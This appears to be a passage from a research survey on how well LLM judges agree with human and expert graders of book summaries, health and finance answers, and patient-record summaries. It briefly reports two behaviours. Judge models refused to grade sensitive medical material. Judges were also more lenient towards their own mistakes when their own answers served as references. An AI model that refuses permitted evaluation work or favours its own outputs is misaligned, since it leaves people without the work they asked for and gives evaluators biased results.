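In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) graded only coherence, which a person can judge from the summary alone. They had GPT-4 write two summaries of each of 100 recent books. GPT-4 could then process only about 8,000 tokens at once, so it summarised each book in pieces and either merged the partial summaries or updated a running one. Four freelancers with proofreading experience highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about it. For example, one summary mentioned "a mysterious man" who introduces the hero to a new idea, and the grader asked who the man was.

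The freelancers marked 1,193 errors. Each summary took about 30 minutes to mark and cost $15, for a total of 100 hours and $3,000. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, so reading them all would have taken nearly 1,000 hours more.

Chang and colleagues then built an LLM judge from GPT-4 that was given the summary and checked one sentence at a time for the same kinds of error. A summary's score was the share of sentences without an error. To validate the judge, they showed the freelancers human and GPT-4 marks on books the freelancers hadn't graded, and asked whether each marked passage was really confusing. The freelancers accepted 79.7% of the human marks and 78.2% of GPT-4's. Reviewing the 1,659 marks cost only $419, about 25 cents each.

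This measures precision but not recall, since nobody checked how many confusing passages the people or GPT-4 had missed. The average scores were also close, at 82.1 and 89.4 for the two sets of summaries with human marks and 82.4 and 90.8 with GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore flagged about as many sentences as the people did, though not necessarily the same ones.

A coherence score also doesn't measure whether a summary is true or complete. Claude 2 had one of the best scores in the study, about 90, when it received 88,000 tokens at a time, but its summary of one family saga left out the entire story of the first generation.

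### Hiring people who had already read the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, did check the facts. They recruited 14 freelancers who had already read recent books for pleasure, and chose 26 of those books, nearly all novels. Famous older books would have made recruitment easier, but a language model may have seen them and their summaries in training. The procedure had four steps:

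1. Five language models summarised each book.
2. GPT-4 split each summary into claims that a reader could understand on their own, with names in place of pronouns.
3. A reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations from the book where possible.
4. The same reader commented on the summary as a whole, including anything important that it left out.

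One claim was that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business. The reader marked it unfaithful because, in the book, the father pays bribes to get his son the job he wants.

The second step can introduce errors, so Kim and colleagues checked 100 claims and found that all matched the summaries. In a separate check of 20 summaries, GPT-4 had left out 3.8% of the sentences, mostly vague statements about the story.

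The readers graded 3,158 claims for $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. Each reader received $200 per book and took about 11 hours to grade its five summaries. Grading several summaries per book yields more labels from each scarce reader, but a reader's misunderstanding of the plot can affect the grades for all five.

Only two of the books had a second reader. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of the 115 claims they both graded, with a kappa of 0.62. Each of the other labels comes from a single reader.

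The readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 69–78% for the other four models. In their comments, they also criticised omissions in 52–85% of summaries, depending on the model. Grading claims one by one can't detect omissions, because it only checks what the summary includes.

### How the judges of 2024 did on unfaithful claims

Kim and colleagues tested LLM judges on seven of the shorter books. They dropped the partly supported and unverifiable claims, which left 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. They gave the judges one claim at a time, with different kinds of evidence. The counts below are estimates from the published F1 scores.

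| Judge and evidence | Unfaithful claims found (of 69) | False alarms (of 654) | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 55 | 534 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, readers' quotations | 57 | 315 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 41 | 219 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 28 | 48 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 41 | 31 | 0.58 |

Even the best judge missed about four in ten unfaithful claims, and more than four in ten of its flags were false alarms. Its F1 on faithful claims was 0.96, but a judge that accepted every claim would have scored 0.95. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that the reader missed, but leaving out the partly supported claims probably made the test easier.

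The judge also wasn't much cheaper than the readers. Sending the whole book to Claude 3 Opus for every claim cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim.

### Why retrieved passages were not enough

The retrieval method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. Five passages of up to 256 tokens each make up about 1% of an average book in the collection. That may be enough to check where a character works, but many errors in book summaries can't be identified from any single passage.

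One summary said that a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. According to the reader, this never happens. No passage in the novel states that it doesn't happen, so a judge can only be sure by knowing the rest of the story. Another summary described a largely linear story as non-linear, and a judge can only disprove this by knowing the order of events across the whole book. Kim and colleagues found that half of the unfaithful claims they analysed required indirect reasoning to disprove.

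Even a relevant passage can be hard to use by itself, because the claims refer to characters by name and the passage may use only "she". This probably helps explain why GPT-4 Turbo did so poorly with the readers' own quotations. With retrieved passages, it found as many unfaithful claims as Claude 3 Opus did with the whole book, but it wrongly flagged about seven times as many faithful ones. It seems to have rejected many true claims because the evidence was elsewhere in the book.

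Karpinska and colleagues tested whether more passages would help. They paid readers to write pairs of nearly identical claims about books they had read, one true and one false. In one pair from the resulting dataset, NoCha, the claims differ only in whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. The claim that she can is false, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. The 1,001 pairs cost about $3,300, including the labels, which the writers supplied as they wrote. Other readers of the same books checked 152 claims and agreed with the labels on 148.

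A model earned credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would earn credit 25% of the time. On a shared set of about 350 pairs, GPT-4o did better as it was given more of the book, getting 29% right with five retrieved passages, 47% with 25, 51% with 50 and 58% with the whole book. Readers who examined 121 pairs thought 48% of the pairs required reasoning over the whole book.

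### Longer context windows and newer models

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Two Gemini models that Karpinska and colleagues tested in 2024 already had windows of one million tokens, enough for several novels. A judge with a window that large doesn't need retrieval to work with a whole book, but it may still miss the right evidence.

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared judging summaries against the whole book with judging them against the relevant passage. They used 16 novels, most of them from 2025. They wrote questions about passages of about 4,000 tokens, gave models the whole book, and had them answer each question with a short summary. Three graduate students agreed on whether each of 600 summary sentences was faithful. GPT-4o matched their verdict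 52.9% of the time with the full book, little better than a coin toss, and 91.6% of the time with the right passage. The majority vote of three crowd workers, who also had the passage, matched it 67.8% of the time. Using the passage also cut the cost of judging from $10.50 to $0.53.

This method works because the researchers know which passage each question came from, but the claims in a summary of a whole book aren't tied to known passages in this way. A judge that sees only one passage may also reject a claim that another part of the novel supports.

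*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) studied even longer sources, the files of civil rights lawsuits, which can exceed 500,000 tokens. The team spent 160 hours on human annotation to test judges that looked for 26 kinds of fact, such as the filing date and the terms of a settlement. GPT-5 scored 72.2 out of 100 when it extracted these facts from an expert's summary. The best score for extracting them from the case file itself was 46.9, by GPT-4.1. The gap suggests that finding facts in a long source was harder for these models than recognising them in a summary, although the two scores come from different models and the judge reading the file may have lost points for true facts that the expert had left out. For cost reasons, the team didn't test its document-searching agent with the strongest closed models, such as GPT-5.5.

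Newer models can also reach a correct answer without finding the evidence for it. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, Claude Opus 4.7 identified both the right pages and the right facts for only about 60% of its correct answers. So a person who spot-checks a judge by reading the evidence it cites would find poor support for some correct verdicts.

*VeriTrail* (2025) extended the FABLES data with the partial summaries that a model writes before the final one. Its specialised method traces each claim back through these stages to show where an error probably began, and it detected unfaithful claims better than strong existing methods did.

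No one appears to have published a repeat of the original FABLES judge test with the leading models of late 2026. These models would probably do much better than Claude 3 Opus, but it is unknown how many unfaithful claims they would miss. Researchers use LLM judges on book summaries anyway: *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) had them compare summaries, sometimes using the same model that wrote them, and cited earlier reports of high correlation with human judgement. Repeating the FABLES test would require copies of the seven books but no new human labels, because Kim and colleagues released theirs. However, newer models may have seen those labels in training, as they may have seen SummEval's grades.

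## Expert questions in nutrition, mental health and finance

Anyone who can read a novel can check a summary of it, given enough time. But an answer about diet and diabetes usually comes without a source to check it against, so the grader has to know the subject already. The best-known evidence that LLM judges can stand in for human graders comes from a test whose human graders weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions.

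### Where the claim of human-level agreement comes from

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, were paid $20 per 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, to compare pairs of answers. The paper calls them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they graded randomly chosen questions rather than ones matched to their fields.

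| Answers compared | GPT-4 and a person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| First part, ties included | 66% | 63% |
| First part, ties excluded | 85% | 81% |
| Second part, ties included | 66% | 67% |
| Second part, ties excluded | 85% | 82% |

The claim that LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other is based largely on results that exclude ties. Excluding ties removes about a third of the votes, probably on the hardest comparisons. Agreement also depended on which models were compared, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

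A judge can also exceed the rate at which humans agree with each other by siding with the more popular answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that picks A will agree with a random person 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also compared both the individual graders and GPT-4 with the majority vote. With ties included, the graders matched the majority 81% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 67% of the time. This comparison unfairly favors the graders, because most pairs of answers had only one or two votes, so a grader's own vote was often the majority.

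GPT-4 therefore agreed with well-educated generalists about as well as they agreed with each other. Specialists might look for different things.

### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges in nutrition and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the answers in their own field. For each pair, they chose the better answer overall and on two specific aspects, such as accuracy or clarity, and gave short reasons. Each expert received a $75 gift card, so the 500 overall choices cost $1,500, or $3 each, including the accompanying aspect choices and reasons.

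GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. Ten crowd workers per field also chose the better answer overall.

| Agreement with GPT-4 on the better answer | Nutrition | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Experts, expert prompt | 68% | 64% |
| Crowd workers, ordinary prompt | 80% | 80% |
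| Crowd workers, expert prompt | 76% | 76% |

The experts agreed with each other 75% of the time on nutrition and 72% on mental health. With the expert prompt, the judge agreed with the experts 68% of the time on nutrition and 64% on mental health, and these are the figures frequently cited.

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers compared GPT-4 with one group choice on each of the 25 questions. If so, the expert prompt improved agreement by one question in each field, and GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers on four or five more questions per field than with the experts. That second difference could be due to chance. Szymanski and colleagues report that it is highly significant, but their test probably counted each person's vote separately, and ten votes on one question are weaker evidence than ten votes spread across ten questions.

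However, the gap between GPT-4 and the experts may be larger than it looks. Under the simple model of independent errors used earlier for panels, people who agree with each other 75% of the time are each right about 85% of the time. An equally accurate judge should match the majority of ten experts nearly 85% of the time, but GPT-4 matched it 64% or 68% of the time.

Agreement on single aspects varied more.

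| Aspect | Nutrition: ordinary / expert prompt | Mental health: ordinary / expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% / 67% | 80% / 80% |
| Clarity | 55% / 60% | 70% / 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% / 80% | 64% / 73% |
| Educational context | 55% / 45% | 60% / 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% / 44% | 67% / 67% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten comparisons, so even the fall from 70% to 40% on clarity is probably a difference of three comparisons. The experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages, and several concerned facts or possible harm. One dietitian wanted an answer for someone with diabetes to stress the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist objected to an answer that gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, because patients may then arrive with a fixed and mistaken idea of themselves. GPT-4's explanations didn't mention such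 problems and often repeated details from the question.

The experts and GPT-4 also disagreed because GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted plain language and no more detail than the client needed. One psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and worry more after reading a long one. Both the experts and GPT-4 favoured answers that referred people to a professional.

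GPT-4's explanations are weaker evidence than the experts'. GPT-4 was asked to explain each choice only after making it, so its explanations may not describe what determined the choice.

### Finance questions with one right answer

Good nutrition advice depends on both the facts and how they are delivered, which makes it hard to tell why a judge and an expert disagree. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested correctness alone. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, choosing questions with one clearly right answer.

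One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects the accounts for 2023. The lease starts in April 2023, with $3,000 due at once and $9,000 due in each of the next two Marches. The reference answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly, which gives $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months to December. Subtracting the $3,000 already paid leaves $4,875 to record as an expense not yet paid. An answer that gave the $3,000 payment as the year's expense might read just as well to someone who didn't know that the cost should be spread over the lease.

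Each question took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found 15 of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, and corrected them.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three grades, each "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". One wrong step made the whole answer incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of answers with no majority for either "correct" or "incorrect".

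Five of the six models then served as judges. Because these models had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human graders.

| GPT-4o's task, and its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
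| Pick the correct answer of two; had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct answer of two; had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade one answer; had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade one answer; had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was of little use as a judge on questions it couldn't answer. The other judges showed much the same pattern. When choosing between two answers to questions it had failed, Phi-4, a smaller model, had a kappa of −0.08 without a human-written reference and 0.75 with one. A small Qwen model with references could also judge better than GPT-4o without them.

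With a reference, GPT-4o's agreement was high even on the questions it had failed, so most of the difficulty seems to have been in knowing the right answer rather than in the questions being harder for anyone to grade.

The repair may be less complete than it looks, because the human graders had the same reference and their guidelines told them to grade as if it were correct. If a reference contained a mistake, the judge and the graders would both follow it and kappa would stay high. The analysts checked the references repeatedly, so such mistakes are probably rare. Still, a kappa of 0.83 mainly shows that GPT-4o can apply an expert's answer to someone else's work. Even with the reference, it fell well short of perfect agreement when grading one answer at a time.

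### Reference answers as a use of expert time

A reference answer can help a judge grade every later model's answer to the same question, while an expert's grade applies to only one output. Suppose three experts each spend ten minutes grading an answer. Grading 12 models' answers to one question would take six hours of expert time, and each additional model would add half an hour. Writing a reference at the pace of the finance analysts would take one hour in total. The experts would still need to grade some answers to check that the judge uses the references properly.

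Checking a model's answer may be less work than writing one. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The average kappa across all five judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with human-confirmed GPT-4o answers, and 0.46 with no reference. The margins of error of the first two overlap. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, so experts could have approved about 109 of its answers and written only the other 51.

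Checking the references is essential, because kappa fell to 0.21 when the researchers deliberately put errors into them, far below the result with no reference. Using a judge's own answers as references also made it more lenient towards its own mistakes. Confirmed answers from a different model might reduce that problem, but the study didn't test this.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, found that references surprisingly matter more for essays and stories than for finance questions. They collected professional writing in Chinese and English and derived from each text an instruction that could have produced it. The original text served as the reference, except in the 10.5% of cases where reviewers preferred a model's version.

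To test GPT-5.2 as a judge, researchers had 36 people with writing backgrounds score texts that models wrote for 200 instructions. The researchers then checked how often GPT-5.2 ranked two texts in the same order as the human scores, and removed parts of its prompt one at a time.

| Writing task | Full prompt | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing passage | 88% | 76% | 72% |
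| Edit a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Write a whole text | 92% | 72% | 56% |

On whole texts, GPT-5.2 without a reference did barely better than guessing, which would give about 50%. Each task had 50 instructions, and the figures are consistent with one pair per instruction. If so, the fall from 92% to 56% is 18 pairs, too many to put down to chance, whereas removing the rubric and removing the reference in the first task gave results only two pairs apart.

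GPT-5.2 could presumably already write an essay, so the reference probably didn't supply missing knowledge as a finance answer does. It may have shown the judge what level of writing to expect, or what the short instruction left unstated. The effect may differ in size with other prompts, since Feng and colleagues designed theirs to include a reference.

### Whether judges match non-experts better

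The crowd workers in the nutrition and mental health study agreed with GPT-4 more than the professionals did. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency on a larger scale in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*. They tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they assembled from 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 human-graded items. On the datasets with graded scores, all 11 models correlated better with non-expert ratings than with expert ratings. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative.

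The experts and non-experts in this comparison mostly graded different datasets, so judges may agree less with experts simply because experts tend to receive harder tasks, such as grading translations. DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety, has labels from both groups. GPT-4o's kappa on it was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd workers, so expertise made almost no difference. But on SummEval, the one judge in Narayanan's comparison agreed far more with the experts than with the crowd workers. A judge seems to agree most with the group whose criteria are closest to its own, and sometimes that group is the experts.

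The type of task mattered at least as much. GPT-4o's results cover nearly the whole range from excellent to useless.

| Task in JUDGE-BENCH | Measure | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Following an ordinary instruction | Kappa | 0.84 |
| Reasoning in maths solutions | Rank correlation | 0.82 |
| Quality of recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | Rank correlation | 0.35 |
| Chinese to English translation, 2023 | Rank correlation | 0.17 |
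| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 |

Refusals partly explain the medical result. Models often gave explanations instead of grades on sensitive material, and the researchers replaced each invalid response with a random one, which pushes agreement towards zero. Refusals don't explain the low scores on translation, however. GPT-4o also wasn't the best judge on every dataset. The open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B did better on SummEval, where it reached 0.54.

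### Tests of newer judges

All these judges except GPT-5.2 in *RAVEL* date from 2023 or 2024, and current models have far more knowledge. Repeating the nutrition and mental health comparisons with a judge from late 2026 would cost little to run, but no one seems to have done it. Tests of newer judges on other expert tasks give mixed results.

The most encouraging result comes from *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts scored 72 machine-written research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. This gap matters because soundness probably depends more than the other qualities on detailed knowledge of the field, but the sample is too small to tell how large the gap is.

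In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open-ended exam answers against a reference, and its kappa with medical experts was 0.65. The researchers had removed one of the six experts as an outlier, which may have raised the kappa. When the judge and the experts disagreed, the experts usually focused on clinically important errors, while the judge relied on overlap with the reference and missed errors it didn't cover. A good reference can thus narrow what a judge looks for, and the judge may then miss a dangerous error on a side issue, especially in an answer that is right on the main point.

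In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied long research reports on computer science. Five freelancers, four of them with doctorates, ranked the reports in sets of three. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and was paid at an average of $31 an hour. Two people ranked each of the 200 sets, for a total of roughly 320 hours and $10,000.

On a strict count, which treats a tie from one expert and a preference from the other as a disagreement, two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs. Giving half credit for such cases raises the figure to 83%. On the strict count, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs. Stronger models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 51.5% and 57.1%. More capable judges had little room to improve because the experts themselves often disagreed.

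Hwang and colleagues also ran two smaller tests. The judge matched experts' preferences on 65% of 60 pairs when they graded reports on questions near their own field, and on 57% of 75 pairs when they wrote questions about research they knew intimately. The researchers conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. That is plausible, but the eight-point gap could be due to chance, and the two tests used different questions.

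Their follow-up gives better support. They showed experts the judge's reasoning when it had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. People working near their field switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. When Zheng and colleagues did something similar with MT-Bench, graders were willing to change their vote in 34% of disagreements. Researchers should therefore record people's grades before showing them the judge's reasoning. Otherwise, some of the agreement they measure may be deference to the judge.

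### Missing knowledge and differing standards

An LLM judge may disagree with an expert because it lacks relevant knowledge or because it applies different criteria for a good answer. When a judge misses harmful diet advice, the cause is mostly a lack of knowledge. Preferring a long list of symptoms to a short one is a difference in criteria, since both lists may be accurate.

Better models should need reference answers less often when they judge. GPT-4o failed about a third of the finance questions, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably fail far fewer. But once every model can answer a question, developers tend to replace it with a harder one. A judge about as capable as the models it grades may then be unable to answer the new questions, and experts will have to supply or check those answers too.

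A verified reference can help diagnose why a judge disagrees with experts. If it brings the judge much closer to the experts on factual questions, the judge probably lacked knowledge. If the judge and experts still disagree, their standards may differ. *RAVEL* suggests some caution, because a reference can also show the judge what standard to apply. Asking experts whether the judge's reasoning is wrong or merely debatable, as Hwang and colleagues did, tests the distinction more directly.

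A more capable model won't necessarily apply an expert's standards unless the prompt states them. Telling GPT-4 to act as a psychologist didn't reliably make it judge like one. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that this instruction made it favour technical language when judging clarity, which the psychologists disliked. An explicit criterion, such as leaving out detail that could alarm an anxious reader, would give the model more guidance than an assigned role.

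Examples of human grading may also help. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, disagreed substantially about whether AI agents had handled personal information appropriately. Showing them crowd workers' annotations of other responses to the same request increased agreement between every pair of judges. It also brought them closer to the researchers' carefully assigned labels, although in that test the annotations could include some of the response being judged. The result shows that examples can convey a grading standard, but because the annotators weren't professionals, it doesn't show whether examples can convey a clinician's standard.

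None of this helps if the experts have different standards. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that on complex tasks such as diagnosis and safety, models agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other. In the computer science study, one expert's rankings followed the relevance and coverage of the reports, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so no judge can match both. Clinicians who grade conversations about suicide risk can also differ in their standards, and averaging their grades may hide this.

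The graders set the standard the judge should follow, so Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing them by the judge's purpose. They recommend deep experts if the judge will assess technical content and near-experts if it will stand in for ordinary users.

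## Summaries of patient records graded by physicians

Grading a summary of a patient's medical record takes clinical training and time to read the record, which can be very long. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, cite an estimate that one in five patients admitted to hospital has a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*. Companies that sell record software are adding language models that summarise these records, and hospitals need a way to check the summaries before physicians rely on them.

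### The PDSQI-9 grading instrument

In January 2025, the same team published a grading form for such summaries in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*. The form, PDSQI-9, adapts an older questionnaire that was made for notes written by clinicians and wasn't designed to catch facts that a language model invents. Graders score eight attributes from 1 to 5 and answer yes or no on the ninth, whether the summary contains stigmatising language.

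| Attribute | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Cited | Statements point to the notes they came from |
| Accurate | Nothing is false or invented |
| Thorough | Nothing important is missing |
| Useful | The content is relevant to the physician who will read it |
| Organized | The order and grouping make the patient's history easy to follow |
| Comprehensible | The wording is clear |
| Succinct | There is no needless repetition |
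| Synthesized | Separate findings are connected into an overall picture |
| Stigmatizing | The language could stigmatise the patient |

The team settled the wording over three rounds of a semi-Delphi process, in which experts comment on a draft and the researchers revise it until the experts broadly agree. They also checked that physicians using the form gave lower scores to deliberately flawed summaries.

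The main test used 200 summaries that three language models wrote about real patients of the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. Each summary covered three to five earlier visits, whose notes typically totaled about 3,000 words. Graders knew the specialty of the physician each summary was for, because a surgeon and a neurologist need different things from the same record.

Seven physicians graded the summaries, spending about ten minutes on each. They completed 779 gradings, about four per summary, which comes to roughly 130 hours. At the $300 hourly consulting rate that Croxford and colleagues use in their cost estimates, the work would have cost about $39,000.

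### Why agreement was both 0.867 and 0.575

The physicians' grades had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867, which looks excellent, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which is well below the usual threshold of 0.8. These figures can both be correct because the ICC measures how reliable the average of several physicians' grades is, while alpha measures how well single grades match.

Like a majority vote, an average cancels out some of the graders' individual errors. If r is the reliability of one physician's grades, the reliability of an average of k physicians is:

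k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table starts from a single-grade reliability of 0.57.

| Physicians averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.90 |

An ICC of 0.867 for the average of five physicians' grades implies an ICC of about 0.57 for one physician, which is almost exactly the alpha. If the average were over four physicians, the ICC for one would be 0.62, and if it were over seven, it would be 0.48. This ICC measures consistency, so unlike alpha it ignores differences in how strictly physicians grade.

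A hospital that has one physician grade each summary should therefore expect reliability nearer 0.57 than 0.87. The published 95% interval for the ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is also implausibly narrow, because seven physicians and 200 summaries are too few to estimate the ICC to within a thousandth.

Physicians can agree even less. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, pairs of hospital residents used eight questions from the older questionnaire to grade summaries of 31 phone calls about heart attack patients. They gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.19.

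### An LLM judge in place of the physicians

Croxford and colleagues used 160 of the 200 summaries to develop an LLM judge and 40 to test it. Like the physicians, the judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the intended reader's specialty and the PDSQI-9 rubric. The researchers ran each single judge seven times per summary, took its median score on each attribute, and compared that with the physicians' median.

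| Judge | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five graded examples in the prompt | 0.818 | 0.677 |
| o3-mini, no examples | 0.803 | 0.665 |
| Three debating copies of o3-mini | 0.768 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no examples | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.332 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the physicians' grades | 0.560 | 0.350 |

The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and it gained very little from the graded examples. A team using a strong model may therefore need few labels to build a judge, though it still needs labels to test one. Training on the physicians' grades helped the small Llama model much more, but it remained well behind o3-mini.

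In the debate, one copy of o3-mini was inclined to score high, another to score low, and a third made the final decision. This went wrong for one summary, whose organisation received a median score of 3 from the physicians. Working alone, o3-mini also gave it 3 because one event was out of place. Both debaters gave 5, including the one meant to score low, and the third copy accepted their score. The overall comparison is slightly unfair to the debate because the researchers ran it only once per summary instead of taking the median of seven runs.

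The debate's one advantage was that its scores fell above and below the physicians' about equally often, while o3-mini alone usually matched them or scored one point higher. The ICC doesn't reflect this leniency, but it could let many summaries that physicians scored 3 pass at a hospital with a pass mark of 4.

The researchers also tried o3-mini on a second task, grading lists of a patient's current medical problems drawn from daily hospital notes. It again had the highest ICC, 0.710 on 31 summaries, although this time they also gave it a reference list from expert annotators.

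One run of o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with about 600 seconds and $50 for a physician. The agreement figures are based on seven runs, which cost about 35 cents per summary, compared with about $200 for four physicians.

### What the judge's 0.818 means

The 0.818 also applies to an average, here of the judge's median and the physicians' median. Nobody would use that average in practice, because the judge is meant to replace the physicians. Inverting the same formula for two graders gives about 0.69 for the judge's agreement with the physicians' median, close to its alpha of 0.677.

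If single physicians agree at 0.57, another physician as reliable as the first seven, grading the same summaries, would be expected to reach about 0.68 against the average of four colleagues. The judge therefore did about as well as one more physician would. The judge's 0.818 and the physicians' 0.867 average over different numbers of graders, so the difference between them doesn't show that the judge was slightly worse.

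Croxford and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing each physician in turn with the judge, and by adding the judge as an eighth rater. Neither change significantly affected the group's ICC, but with only 40 summaries, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Another problem is that the ICC appears to pool the scores for different attributes. Summaries may generally score higher on some attributes than on others, and a judge can raise its ICC just by reproducing that pattern. For example, a judge could put two summaries in the wrong order on both of two attributes and still match the physicians on which attribute gets higher scores.

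| Summary and attribute | Physicians | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A, Comprehensible | 5 | 4 |
| B, Comprehensible | 4 | 5 |
| A, Synthesized | 2 | 1 |
| B, Synthesized | 1 | 2 |

The ICC over all four rows is 0.89, even though the judge's scores don't identify the better summary. The real judge was surely not this bad, and Croxford and colleagues show that its scores on most attributes were closer to the physicians' than GPT-4o's were. But a single overall ICC can't show how well the judge detects inaccurate summaries or omissions, which are the faults most likely to harm a patient.

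Pooling also makes the result look more certain than it is. The published 95% interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as narrow as it would be with 300 independent scores. But the scores for one summary aren't independent, since a long, confused summary may lose marks on several attributes at once. With 40 independent scores, the interval would run from about 0.66 to 0.90. The right width is between these two, because nine scores for a summary give more information than one. With the wider interval, the judge could be clearly worse or clearly better than an extra physician.

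Measuring how well a judge detects rare errors requires an even larger sample. If five of the 40 summaries had contained a dangerous mistake and the judge had caught all five, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%.

Some of the researchers work for Epic Systems, which sells record software, and the full prompt is in Epic's public code repository. *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*, an article from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, also lists Epic among the developers of PDSQI-9. A vendor of AI summaries benefits if hospitals accept a cheap way to check them. This is a good reason for a team without that interest to repeat the test with other physicians and another hospital's records, though it isn't evidence of a mistake. Reanalysing the original grades is harder because privacy rules limit access to the full data.

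For now, the result best supports using the judge to compare versions of a summarisation system on similar records, provided it is equally lenient towards both, which may not hold if the versions use different models. Croxford and colleagues looked for this bias and found no significant difference in how well GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B agreed with the physicians on summaries from different models. GPT-4o also gave its own summaries lower scores than Mixtral gave them, but this is weak evidence against self-preference because Mixtral was lenient in general.

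### A panel of judges in MedHELM

In May 2025, Bedi, Cui and colleagues published MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. Thirteen of them have open-ended answers, which are graded by a "jury" of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model gives an answer separate grades from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the average of the nine grades.

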